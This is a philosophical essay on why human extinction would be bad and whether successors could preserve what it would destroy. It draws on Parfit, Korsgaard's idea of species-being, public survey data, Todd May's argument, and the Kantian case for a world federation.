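# Human extinction, humanity's collective agency, and whether successors could preserve what would be lost

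## What is being asked, and what the words mean

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Most people think it would be bad, and philosophers have given very different reasons why. Those reasons lead to different answers about how much the world would lose if humanity died out but something else carried on its work. A successor makes no difference to someone who objects only to the deaths. Someone who objects to the loss of future people's happiness may think little is lost, provided the successor is happy. Others might think that even contented machines working through the open problems of physics would lack whatever mattered about human beings.

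The study of human extinction is young. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Torres (2025) attributes its late start to two old beliefs. The first was the Great Chain of Being, the idea that creation is complete and perfect, so no kind of creature could ever disappear. The second was the Christian expectation that eternal life would follow the end of the world. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the first in the early nineteenth century, and the second lost its influence among the educated classes soon after. Philosophers have compared the rival positions systematically only since about 2015, and their vocabulary still causes trouble.

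### Dying out and being gone

Going extinct is the process by which the last humans die, and being extinct is the lasting state in which there are none. If a pandemic killed everybody within a year, humanity would be going extinct during that year and would still be extinct a thousand years later. Torres imagines two people who agree that such a pandemic would be bad. One thinks so because eight billion people would suffer and die early. The other shares that reason, but also has in mind all the people who would never exist. They would disagree if everyone alive instead freely decided to have no children and lived out a full and comfortable life. The first person would have nothing to object to, while the second would still think that something terrible had happened.

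The other distinction concerns what comes after extinction. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) is a polemic against the ambitions of technology leaders, but its definitions are useful whether or not one accepts its argument. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for ever, whether or not anything takes its place. Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist and leaves no successors. An asteroid that killed every human would cause both. If people engineered a new species from their own genes, and the last unmodified humans then died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

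A successor, in this sense, is a being or system that is not *Homo sapiens*, comes from humanity by descent or design, and takes humanity's place. This definition is broad enough to include, as Torres points out, an artificial intelligence that killed everyone to make paperclips. Torres therefore adds a third term, normative extinction, for cases where successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Philosophers disagree about what successors ought to have, so the term has no agreed scope.

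Writers also disagree about the word "humanity", as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. Some use it to include any descendants whose interests matter morally about as much as ours do, so *Homo sapiens* could vanish without "human extinction" taking place. Two people can then both oppose human extinction while one hopes to preserve the species and the other hopes to replace it. It is safer to keep "human" for *Homo sapiens*, so that we don't settle how much a successor could preserve by definition, without an argument.

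### Parfit's second gap

The best-known puzzle about extinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

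Parfit expected most people to think the first gap greater, and by number of deaths they would be right. With eight billion people alive, the first gap contains 7.92 billion deaths and the second 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the second gap very much greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the 80 million survivors of the lesser war could start again. If Parfit was right, something about extinction other than the deaths must make the second gap greater. He noticed that people could agree with him for different reasons. A utilitarian would point to the lost happiness, while someone who cared little for sums of happiness could point to the sciences, the arts and the slow progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie ahead.

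Parfit's third outcome leaves no successor, so the extinction in it is both terminal and final. We can add a fourth outcome, in which the war kills everyone and a successor then continues from where humanity stopped. How much the successor would narrow the gap between the second and third outcomes depends entirely on what makes the third worse.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of the comparison to the public, replacing the 99 per cent with 80. This change puts 1.6 billion deaths into the second gap, which should, if anything, have made people more likely to call it the greater. Yet only 23 per cent of the 213 British respondents who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order did so, compared with 19 per cent in an American sample and 37 per cent among Oxford students. The share choosing the second gap rose to 44 per cent of the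 British sample when the victims were zebras, and to 50 per cent when a short text asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77 per cent when the text promised that survivors would go on to a very long and far happier future.

That last number may reflect concern for culture rather than for happiness, because respondents had also read in the same text that if everyone died "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". A later survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), gives this reading some support. It found that between 66 and 70 per cent of its American and Chinese participants called extinction within the next century bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The reasons that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress,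 the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. Surveys cannot settle what makes extinction bad, but these suggest that people other than philosophers care about lost progress.

### Happy lives, and whether adding them helps

The most familiar account of the second gap is the welfare explanation, which holds that extinction is bad because it prevents the well-being of future lives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes it as an appeal to the value of increasing the number of flourishing lives ever lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, 500 trillion people could be still to come, more than 60,000 for each person now alive. If each of those lives would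 add something good to the world, the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would be a small part of the loss from extinction.

The welfare explanation also allows that successors could replace humans. If what matters is that there are good lives, then the lives of engineered descendants or conscious machines would matter as much as equally good human lives, and it would be better if the successors were happier than humans.

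The main objection, which is older than the debate about extinction, is that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton repeats this slogan in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* Few couples think they wrong anyone, or leave the world worse, by not having a child who would have been happy, but most people think it bad to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. They call its first half the principle of neutrality, the view that adding lives worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. If the principle is true, Sagan's 500 trillion people add nothing to the second gap, however happy they would have been.

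Clifton raises a separate difficulty for theories that only add up happiness. A vast dystopia could contain more net happiness than a small utopia, yet losing the utopia seems terrible and losing the dystopia does not.

Neutrality also has awkward consequences, which Mogensen sets out using an argument from the philosopher John Broome. The argument involves only two people and a few numbers for how well their lives go, where a life above zero is worth living.

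| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

A defender of neutrality cannot take "neither better nor worse" to mean "exactly as good". If B and C were each exactly as good as A, they would be exactly as good as each other, but C is better than B for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea. The defender has to say instead that A is neither better than B, worse than B, nor equally good, so the two cannot be ranked.

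D and E contain the same two people, but E has a higher total, equally shared, so E is better than D. By neutrality, D is not worse than A, so E is not worse than A either. Yet E differs from A only in a loss to Afryea and a supposedly neutral addition, so the neutral addition has cancelled the badness of the loss. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy" and gives it up. Other philosophers keep it and abandon the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Their choice helps answer the common complaint that anyone who accepts the asymmetry must welcome extinction, because a few future lives will be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. The complaint fails if happy lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones.

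But this greed can also cancel a gain. B is better than F, and by neutrality B is not better than A, so F is not better than A. Yet Afryea gains in F, and the only other change is neutral. With more newcomers, the same steps can cancel a larger gain. If a thousand newcomers take Beom-seok's place, each at 1 in F and at 5 in B, they cancel any gain to Afryea of less than 4,000 units.

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain the second gap by some value other than welfare. Neutrality is their reason to look for another value, but it could also cancel that value, because the people who would carry it forward are themselves a neutral addition. Mogensen concludes only that this could happen, but anyone who offers such an explanation still needs to say why the value they propose would survive.

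The original objection can also apply to rival accounts of why extinction is bad. Clifton considers the proposal that extinction is bad because it ends rational activity, and finds that a version of the same slogan applies: we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people.

### Three families of view

Another response to neutrality is to deny that the second gap is special. Torres calls this an equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. The last 80 million deaths are as terrible as any other 80 million, and humanity's absence adds nothing to the badness. Equivalence theorists usually argue that nobody is there to suffer from that absence, and that what harms no one cannot be bad. On this view, a successor makes no difference to how bad extinction is unless it does the killing or comforts the dying.

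Further-loss theorists hold that being extinct is bad in addition to any harm involved in going extinct. They include Parfit, anyone who accepts the welfare explanation, and most people who reject that explanation and appeal instead to the loss of science or art. They must regard extinction as a loss even if it comes about because everyone freely chooses not to have children.

Pro-extinctionists believe that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most do not want anyone killed. David Benatar, the best-known living example, recommends that people stop having children and, as Mogensen reports, thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life of any kind. On that view, a successor able to suffer would remove the only advantage of extinction. Torres also counts as pro-extinctionists those transhumanists who would like a superior species to replace ours. They would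 object that humanity, as they use the word, survives in its successors, so whether the label fits them depends on the definition of "human".

Torres's scheme sorts people by whether they think being extinct matters, not by what they think of successors. Further-loss theorists in particular can hold opposite views on successors, depending on which loss they have in mind.

### What a successor might preserve

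Leaving welfare aside, a successor might preserve any of four things.

The first is meaning for people now alive. Much of what people do gets part of its point from the expectation that others will come after them. Few would plant an oak avenue or begin a two-hundred-year study if they knew they were the last generation. The living would suffer this loss before the end, so even an equivalence theorist can count it. However admirable a successor was, it could help only if people could know about it in advance and care about it.

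Another candidate is the collective agent, a group whose procedures and institutions make some decisions and actions count as the group's own. The standard example is a state, which decides when its legislature passes a law and acts when its officials enforce it. Christine Korsgaard, drawing on Marx and Kant, argues that human beings think of their whole species as a "we" and are committed to making it an agent of this kind. A state can outlive all its current citizens because new ones replace them. It is much less clear whether a "we" that began as human could outlive every human if nonhuman members replaced them.

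Extinction could also mean the loss of humanity's projects. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops the idea that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone, and contrasts this with the view that what matters is the welfare humanity could still have achieved. Science is the obvious example of a goal-directed project, meaning one with an end that its participants can approach or reach. To continue such a project, a successor seems to need competence above all, and might not have to be happy or resemble us. But a result that no human ever learns of might only resemble the completion of a human project.

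The last kind of value is the value of humanity itself. Fanciullo defends the welfare explanation in *Why prevent human extinction?*, but lists among its recent competitors the claim that humanity has final value, which is value for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. People often value a particular painting this way, and would not feel that a better one made up for its destruction. If humanity has this kind of value, a successor could preserve it only by still being the same thing, in some sense that needs spelling out, and not by being better. Mogensen accordingly expects those who want to conserve humanity not to accept descendants who have become radically alien.

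A successor could preserve some of the four without the others. A machine without consciousness that finished physics, built in secret so that nobody alive took comfort in it, might preserve a project and nothing else. A planet of blissful creatures bred from human stock, with no memory of human beings and no interest in what humans had been trying to do, could contain all the happiness of Sagan's 500 trillion people and preserve none of the four.

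## The last tortoise and the last human being

Lonesome George was a giant tortoise from Pinta, one of the Galápagos Islands. A scientist found him in 1971, when biologists believed Pinta tortoises were already extinct, and nobody found another in the remaining forty years of his life. Korsgaard mentions George when she asks whether extinction is bad for the members of a species, leaving aside its effects on ecosystems.

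Korsgaard thinks that for most animals, going extinct is bad but being extinct is not. While a species is dying out, a new predator may be eating its members, or a competitor may be taking their food. George could not find a mate. These are real misfortunes, but each could happen to an animal whose species was flourishing elsewhere. Korsgaard allows that animals may have some stake in their immediate offspring and the community they live with, but she thinks they have none in whether any of their kind exist a thousand years later.

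The last human being might be an old woman in good health with plenty to eat. She would be lonely, as George may have been. She would also know that nobody would ever read what she wrote or benefit from anything her parents' generation had fought for. Korsgaard thinks this second kind of loss is peculiar to humans and would be close to catastrophic.

Some people think extinction can be bad without being bad for any creature. On an Oxford ethics blog, Faria discusses the claim that losing a species makes the world worse "even if it is bad for no one". She finds this implausible because it would justify intense conservation efforts even if individual animals were seriously harmed. Korsgaard's view of value also rules out the claim. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, a summary of her book on animals, Korsgaard (2022) calls value "tethered": whatever is good must be good for someone, and whatever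 is important must be important to someone. Things can go well or badly from a tortoise's point of view, but a species has no point of view. On her view, then, human extinction can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and she uses the idea of species-being to explain why it is bad for us.

### Species-being in Feuerbach and Marx

The idea comes from German philosophy of the 1840s. In *Essence of Christianity* (1841), Feuerbach argued that humans have religion and animals do not because only humans are conscious in the strict sense. An animal feels itself to be an individual and can tell one thing from another, but it cannot think about its own species. Because humans can, they have an inner life as well as an outer one. A person thinking alone is both "I" and "You", able to take another's place in a conversation with herself. Feuerbach believed that science has the same origin, since it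 deals with kinds and not just individuals.

Feuerbach also concluded that a person can recognise her own understanding as limited only because she can think of a species whose understanding is not. He considered people vain and lazy if they assumed that whatever baffled them must baffle everyone. His idea suggests one reason to fear extinction, though he was not discussing it. People can put up with how little they will understand or finish because others may do the rest. If there were no others, humanity's limits would be those of its last members.

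In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx agreed that a human being takes the species as an object, but added that people do this in practice, through their work, as well as in theory. In his view, an animal is at one with what it does, whereas a human can make her own activity the object of her will. Bees, beavers and ants build only what they or their young immediately need, but humans also build when no need is pressing, and they care whether the result is beautiful. By doing so they make a world in which they can recognise themselves.

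Marx wrote the manuscripts between April and August 1844, and they first appeared in print in 1932. In them, he criticised wage labour. He argued that when a worker's product belongs to someone else and the work is only a way of staying alive, free and conscious activity becomes a means of survival, when it ought to be the point of human life. Marx called this estrangement from one's species-being, and thought it also estranged people from one another. On this view, social conditions can damage species-being while the species continues.

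Elsewhere in the manuscripts, Marx argues that even a scientist working alone is engaged in a social activity, because her language and materials come from other people. He concludes that a person's individual life and species-life are not different things. Death seems to contradict this, because the individual perishes while the species carries on, which Marx calls "a harsh victory of the species over the particular individual". He replies briefly that an individual is only one particular species-being, and therefore mortal. He does not consider what would happen to the unity of individual and species if the species died as well.

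### How Korsgaard gets from reasons to humanity

Korsgaard uses "species-being" to mean the human tendency to identify as a member of one's species and to think of the species as "we". People ask whether "we" will ever cure cancer or reach distant solar systems. They think of their lives as stories and fit them into larger stories about a nation or a movement, and often into the story of humanity. In medieval Europe, the story of humanity ran from the Bible to the Last Judgement, and since the Enlightenment it has mostly been about technical progress and growing equality. Korsgaard accepts that many social animals have something that works like a "we" for their family or group, but she denies that any of them extend it to their whole species. They also wouldn't have much of a story to tell, since the history of an animal species consists mainly of things that happened to it.

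Korsgaard's explanation of this difference starts with how animals perceive the world. She thinks they generally see things with their practical meaning built in. An antelope that sees a lion is presumably afraid, but it need not notice its fear, because it simply sees the lion as a thing to run from. An intelligent animal can learn new meanings, for instance that porcupines are best avoided. Rationality, as she uses the word, is the separate ability to notice what is making us want to act and ask whether it gives us a good reason to. A woman facing the lion can notice that fear is making her want to run, but if a child is in danger, she may decide that her fear is not a good reason to run.

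Once people can reject a motive, their actions are up to them in a way that an antelope's are not. Even someone who gives in to temptation could have refrained, so the action expresses something about who she is. In judging their motives, people therefore come to judge themselves, as brave or cowardly, generous or selfish. They also judge themselves on much besides morality. Teenagers want to be cool, and people who think they are worthless sometimes kill themselves. Korsgaard believes that no other animal judges itself this way, and she is surprised that discussions of what makes humans different so seldom mention it.

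Unlike George, human beings therefore need to think well of themselves. They meet this need through what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. She might, for example, value herself as a good parent, teacher or friend.

Philosophers disagree about what makes such a description worth valuing. Some would say that certain things simply are good, and that we do well by aligning ourselves with them. Korsgaard, as a Kantian, holds instead that an end is good if a person can choose it in a way that everyone could endorse. This rules out ends that others have reason to object to, and gives a special place to ends that everyone shares. People can therefore value themselves as contributors to the continuing life of humanity. Drawing on Kant's theory of right, Korsgaard regards humanity as potentially a single collective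 agent.

The last step is the hardest to accept. Everyone could endorse a man's devotion to his sick brother, but that doesn't make it a contribution to humanity, and he may find it worthwhile whether or not humanity survives. Korsgaard can reply that she gives shared ends only a special place among good ends, and that she calls contributing to humanity an important source of meaning, not the only one. But then how much a person would lose through extinction depends on how much of her life's value comes from this source, which surely varies a great deal.

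Kantians normally take "everyone" to mean all rational beings, and a rational successor could endorse human ends and share many of them. Nothing in the argument so far requires the others to be *Homo sapiens*. That restriction comes from species-being, because when people think about their place in history, the "we" they have in mind is human.

### Why death could be worse for a tortoise

Most people who write about animal ethics think that death is a greater loss for a human being than for any other animal. Korsgaard disputes their reasons one at a time. Some say that human lives contain better things, such as music and philosophy. She replies that what is good for a creature depends on its capacities, so a horse isn't missing out on opera, just as people aren't missing out on hay.

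Others appeal to the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between desires that give a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book, and desires that matter only if she is going to be alive anyway. A squirrel's interest in next winter's nuts might be of the second sort. Korsgaard answers that life is itself good for the creature living it, unless something specific makes it bad, so the squirrel needs no further reason to live.

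The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that human lives have the structure of a story, which death can cut short. But stories also need endings. An animal that could raise a new litter every year forever might never have had enough of life, whereas Bernard Williams thought that an immortal human would eventually find life pointless.

If these replies succeed, they remove the reasons for thinking human death worse than the death of other animals. Korsgaard goes further and says that death can in one sense be worse for most animals than for us, because species-being gives people something to weigh against death. A person can die resisting an injustice and think it worthwhile, and an author may run into a fire to save the only copy of a great novel. For most animals, death ends everything that could be good for them, and the closest thing to an exception is the survival of their offspring.

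The claim is modest. A woman who dies for a cause at thirty loses as many years as one who dies in an accident at that age, and most deaths serve no cause. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that value is tethered. Sebo (2019) explains in a review of *Fellow Creatures* that Korsgaard thinks we generally cannot compare lives across species, because no common standard applies to them. She makes an exception for things that are good for both creatures, such as food and water. Life itself may be another exception, but that would need an argument.

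Korsgaard's claim about extinction is easier to defend, since it requires only that people have a stake in the distant future of their species and tortoises do not. The two claims are connected, because the person who dies resisting injustice needs others to enjoy the juster world, and the rescued novel needs readers. Everyone's death is therefore made much worse by the same attachment that softens a single death.

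### Who "we" are, and who would lose

Not everyone identifies with the species. A nationalist may see his life as part of his nation's story and care little about the rest of humanity, and a contented gardener may not see her life as part of any story. Korsgaard can reply that species-being is a moral commitment as well as a natural tendency, so people who don't identify with humanity are making a mistake. But this changes the claim, because even if the gardener ought to care about humanity's future, she doesn't, and the loss of that future will not take away anything that gave her life meaning.

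The reply also relies on Kantian premises that many philosophers reject. Sebo is sceptical of Korsgaard's argument that anyone who values anything must value all other people as ends, but suggests that most of us may in fact be committed to valuing them this way. A defender of species-being could fall back on a similar claim, that most people may identify with humanity even if reason does not require it. Extinction would then be bad for most people because of what they happen to care about.

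"We" has often meant only some of us. Korsgaard notes jarring moments in older philosophy when it becomes clear that the author did not expect women, the lower classes or people of other races to be reading. Her example is the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who late in *The Methods of Ethics* turns out to be addressing intellectuals who might reform morality. He advises them to be careful about disturbing ordinary people's belief in absolute rules. People excluded from that "we" have less reason to find value in contributing to it. The same is true of Marx's wage labourer, whose contribution belongs to someone else.

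These exclusions also show that the "we" can grow. So far it has grown by including people who were already human and could appeal to that fact. An engineered descendant or a machine would need some other basis for claiming to belong.

Korsgaard points to an objection to her own claim that animals have no stake in the survival of their species. In a footnote, she refers readers to a chapter of *Fellow Creatures* for an argument that they do. She summarises the chapter as showing that we have no reason to preserve species as such, but do have reason to preserve the communities that individual animals depend on for their welfare.

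Suppose elephants live well only in herds with both young and old. Each generation then needs the next one, so elephants could not die out without harming some elephants, even if nobody killed any. But no elephant needs there to be elephants in a thousand years. This argument gives each generation a stake only in its immediate successors, which is less than Korsgaard attributes to people. It also applies much better to elephants than to giant tortoises, which don't depend on one another in the same way.

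*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* argues that a species has a well-being made up of what benefits its members considered together as part of the species. The survival of the species could be one of those benefits. If so, extinction could be bad for tortoises as a group even if no single tortoise had a stake in the future, and the contrast with humans would be less sharp.

The most important objection for comparing theories of extinction concerns who bears the loss. Korsgaard describes human extinction as removing a source of meaning from our individual lives, and refers to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's work on the last generation. That is a loss to the living, so even an equivalence theorist can count it. If value is tethered, humanity's absence after the last woman has died is not bad at all. A catastrophe that killed everyone instantly and without warning would seem to avoid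 the loss of meaning, since nobody would have time to find life pointless.

The example of the author who runs into the fire suggests a reply. He dies for a book that he will never see anyone read, and Korsgaard thinks he can have a greater stake in his contribution than in his own life. If that stake can outlast him, a second fire that destroyed the manuscript would be bad for him even after his death. By the same reasoning, sudden extinction would be bad for everyone who had ever worked for the sake of later generations. The loss would then be far larger than one confined to the people alive at the end, but Korsgaard would have to accept the disputed view that events can harm the dead.

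### Zebras and people

According to Korsgaard, the end of a species matters much more to humans than to other animals. Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of Parfit's comparison, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. One version replaced humanity with the world's zebras, chosen because their extinction would have little effect on people. The responses to this version seem at first to show that the public takes the opposite view to Korsgaard's. Another version made humans sterile instead of killing them.

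The table shows how many of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected thought the second step, from 80 to 100 per cent, was worse than the first.

| Catastrophe | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) |
| Zebras die | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) |
| Humans become sterile | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) |

People who give these answers may still care more about the survival of humanity than that of zebras, because the question compared two steps within a single species. Suppose someone rates the badness of the first step at 1,000 for humans and 2 for zebras, and the badness of the second at 500 for humans and 5 for zebras. She will say that the second step is worse than the first for zebras but not for humans, even though she thinks the final loss of humanity is a hundred times worse than the final loss of zebras.

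Schubert and colleagues similarly suggest that people feel so strongly for human victims that the deaths dominate their judgement, while they feel less strongly for zebras. The sterility version tests this explanation by removing the deaths. In Britain the result was much the same as for zebras, as the researchers had predicted. In the United States the rise from 19 to 29 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), while the rise for zebras was clear.

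The American result could have another explanation. Campaigns to save animals usually ask people to care about species, so many people may have learned to think of zebras mainly as a species to preserve and of humans as individuals. On either explanation, participants were judging extinction from outside, as people who might regret the loss of zebras. Korsgaard asks what zebras themselves have at stake, which the survey did not cover.

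Answers also depended heavily on who was asked. When the researchers gave the human version to people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the second step was worse.

Coleman and colleagues repeated the simpler question of whether human extinction would be bad, but not the zebra comparison. In the earlier research, 143 of 183 Americans (78 per cent) said it would be bad, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of participants in the new surveys. The difference need not reflect a change of opinion, because participants in the new surveys could answer "neither good nor bad" and were asked specifically about the next hundred years. Between 6.5 and 9.1 per cent said that extinction would be good.

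### What other animals would gain

The best argument for that minority's view is the way humans treat other animals. Korsgaard calls this the dark side of species-being. People have identified so thoroughly with their own species that they have factory-farmed and hunted other animals and destroyed their habitats, with little regard for their suffering. She concludes that human extinction would be an "unmitigated boon" to every other animal except pets in good homes.

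That is probably too strong. If humans vanished tomorrow, billions of farm animals would die of thirst in locked sheds. Extinction would stop people from breeding more of them, but on Korsgaard's own theory it is hard to say who would benefit, since nothing can be good for an animal that never exists. The gain to wild animals is easier to explain, because those already alive would have more room and no human hunters.

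Korsgaard also cannot subtract the animals' gain from the human loss, because she thinks that tethered goods do not add up across different creatures. Instead she asks what humans are entitled to do. Trainer, in *Fellow Creatures by Christine Korsgaard*, reports her view that humans are basically entitled to preserve their species, but that this "is the kind of right we can forfeit" by continuing to abuse other animals.

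The philosopher Todd May is willing to do the weighing. In a 2018 New York Times essay, which also appeared in Gulf News as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he suggests that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He thinks it would be a tragedy because art, science and a certain kind of wonder would disappear. He considers the objection that nobody would be left to miss them, and answers that people take part in these practices because the practices are worthwhile, so their end would be a loss to the world. Korsgaard could not say this, because her theory rules out a loss to the world that is a loss to nobody.

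May then asks how many people we should be willing to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thinks that even one innocent person would be too many. Unless animals matter vastly less than humans, he argues, the suffering that people inflict on them must outweigh everything that human culture adds. According to a summary of his later book at Next Big Idea Club, more than a million pigs a year die on the way to slaughter. May does not conclude that anyone now alive ought to die. He distinguishes people who already exist, and have much to lose, from future people whose lives would never begin.

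The Shakespeare test does not fully support May's conclusion. It compares the loss of works of art with the loss of lives, but human extinction would also prevent an enormous number of human lives, many of them happy. Anyone who counts those lives as a loss has a reason to want humanity to continue besides preserving Shakespeare. May can leave them out only if he accepts something like the principle of neutrality.

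His argument also assumes that people will go on treating animals as they do now. In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a Daily Philosophy review of May's book *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), Ian James Kidd takes May to be saying that the world might be better off without us if we cannot learn to live in it more decently. Kidd wonders whether humans should instead stay to repair some of the damage. May is fairly sympathetic to the idea of a much smaller population, but he worries that it might grow back and the harm begin again.

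May therefore objects to humanity's conduct, which could change without extinction or continue after it. A successor that took over our farms along with our science would leave the pigs no better off. A smaller human population that had given up factory farming would remove much of May's case and keep the shared future in which Korsgaard thinks people find much of their value.

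## A world federation: the Kantian argument that humanity must become one agent

Korsgaard thinks that people ought to regard humanity as a "we", whether or not they already do. She takes her argument from Kant's theory of right, the part of his moral philosophy that concerns what people may force one another to do. The argument begins with an ordinary claim, such as "this field is mine", and ends with world government:

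1. A right is a claim that its holder may enforce.
2. Nobody has a duty to respect other people's rights without some assurance that they will respect his.
3. Only a state can give everyone that assurance.
4. So anyone who claims a right commits herself to the existence of a state.
5. The earth is round and its surface is limited, so a claim to part of it is a claim against everyone who lives on it.
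6. So anyone who claims a right commits herself to a world state or federation.
7. A world federation would make humanity a collective agent.

Practically everyone claims some rights. If the argument works, practically everyone has therefore taken on a commitment to humanity's becoming one agent.

### Two farmers and a meadow

Suppose Ana and Bram farm on opposite sides of a stream, in a place with no government. Both have always grazed their animals on a nearby meadow. One day Ana fences off the meadow and says it is hers.

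If Ana has a right to the meadow, she may use force to keep it. In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant treats having a right and having permission to compel as the same thing, so a creditor's right to repayment is permission to make the debtor pay. Most moral claims don't permit force. Bram shouldn't insult Ana, or stand by while she struggles with a gate, but she may not force him to behave better. Kant allows force only against something that itself interferes with a person's freedom, such as Bram taking Ana's hay.

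Ana's fence also gives Bram a new obligation. Kant argues that Bram need not accept it unless she guarantees to treat his land the same way, because otherwise he would be at her mercy. He doesn't have to wait until she cheats him, because he knows from his own case how readily people take advantage of weaker people.

Ana could promise to leave Bram's land alone, but Kant thinks a promise is not enough, because one person's will cannot make law for another. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, finds three defects in Kant's state of nature, the condition of people without a state. Nobody can acquire a right to anything, nobody can enforce acquired rights, and nobody can settle how those rights apply to a particular case except by imposing his own judgement on the other party. The last defect would remain even if both farmers were honest. Suppose a flood shifts the stream and leaves a strip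 of good soil on Ana's side. She and Bram may sincerely disagree about who owns it. If either decides, the other is subject to a neighbour's will. They need a court that belongs to neither of them and has the power to enforce its decisions.

Until there is such a court, Ana's right is provisional. She may defend the meadow, but Bram has no duty to stay out. Her right becomes conclusive when a state secures her land and everyone else's. In the meantime, Kant thinks, she may compel Bram to join her in setting up a court. Bram's only alternative, according to Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), is to leave the neighbourhood.

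Korsgaard uses the distinction between provisional and conclusive rights to solve a puzzle about people whose rights the law does not recognise. A slave can make the same complaint by saying that he has no rights or that his owner is violating them. A law that frees him cannot be a gift from society, because his freedom was never society's to give. On Kant's account, he already had a provisional right to freedom, and the law makes it conclusive by securing it.

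Now suppose Ana and Bram set up a court for their valley. Herders from the next valley have always watered their animals at the stream, and they never agreed to the court. To them, its rulings are only what Ana and Bram happen to want. The court must therefore include the herders, and then the herders' neighbours. Eventually it covers a whole country, which shares no court with the country next door, much as Ana and Bram once shared none.

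Kant observes that people cannot avoid one another altogether on a globe, as they could have on an infinite plain. The globe's surface is limited and everyone originally has a right to it, including any land that one person encloses. He concludes that everything people acquire remains theirs only provisionally until the social contract includes the whole human race. That would apply to every house and field in the world today, even those with registered owners. Kant assumed that all the parties to the contract would be human.

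### How strong the argument is

Many philosophers would say that Bram has a duty even without an assurance. John Locke thought that people own property before there is any state, that others already have a duty to respect it, and that government remedies the inconvenience of having everyone judge his own case. On Locke's view, Bram does wrong if he tramples Ana's crops, and her claim to the meadow commits her only to respecting other people's claims. Kant's view has the odd consequence that Ana may fight Bram off even though he does her no wrong by coming in. Kant accepted this, holding that people who choose to remain in a lawless condition do one another no injustice even when they fight, although choosing to remain in it is wrong in the highest degree.

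The argument also works better for property than for other rights. Kant thought everyone has one right from birth, the right to freedom, which does not depend on any legal act. The defects Ripstein describes mainly affect rights that people acquire. Korsgaard applies the argument to rights in general, so she has to say that where there is no state, a slave may fight for his freedom but his owner has no duty of right to let him go. She could add that the owner still acts immorally, but her claim about the slave would remain much harder to believe than the same claim about a meadow.

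Another difficulty is that the step from a single state to a world federation assumes that states face one another as individuals do, and Kant changed his mind about how far this is true.

### A world state or a league

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), expected war and its costs to drive states into a league, where even the smallest would owe its security to "a united power" and common laws. By 1795 he held that reason demands a world republic, but that because states do not want one, the best hope is a "negative surrogate", a league that holds back war although hostility might break out again at any time. Two years later he recommended a permanent congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, and contrasted it with the United States, whose constitution, he thought, made its union permanent. He also feared that a government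 could not protect its members if it covered too large an area. *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations* (Wyrębska-Đermanović, 2019) finds his position vague enough to have encouraged contradictory interpretations.

Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that the later view is consistent. She thinks Kant originally wanted a federation with the power to coerce its members, and later gave up the idea that states may force one another to join. On her reading, he still regarded a world federation as the ideal and saw the voluntary league as a step towards it. Katz disagrees about the early essay, and argues in *Kant's 'Bund'* that Kant meant the federation to be voluntary from the start.

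Kleingeld explains persuasively why states differ from individuals. When Ana forces Bram to accept a court, they have no law between them to lose, so Kant thinks that even a bad court is an improvement. A country already has law inside its borders, so if a powerful neighbour forces it into a federation, its citizens might lose their courts and liberties. Even if the federation governed them better, their neighbour would have overridden their right to make their own laws.

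Korsgaard can accept all this, because she claims only that people are committed to a federation, not that anyone may impose one. She leaves open whether anything short of world government could guarantee everyone's rights. But a league that its members can leave gives rather little assurance, and assurance was the reason for wanting a federation. If humanity never forms more than a league, Ana's title to the meadow will always be provisional.

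It is also doubtful that such a league would make humanity an agent. Ana and Bram might get all the assurance they need from separate treaties and courts, with one body for rivers and another for trade, and then no single body would decide or act for everyone.

### Is humanity an agent yet?

Korsgaard takes the state as her model of a collective agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more general account in *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on those goals in light of that representation. It must also keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which is surprisingly hard for a group.

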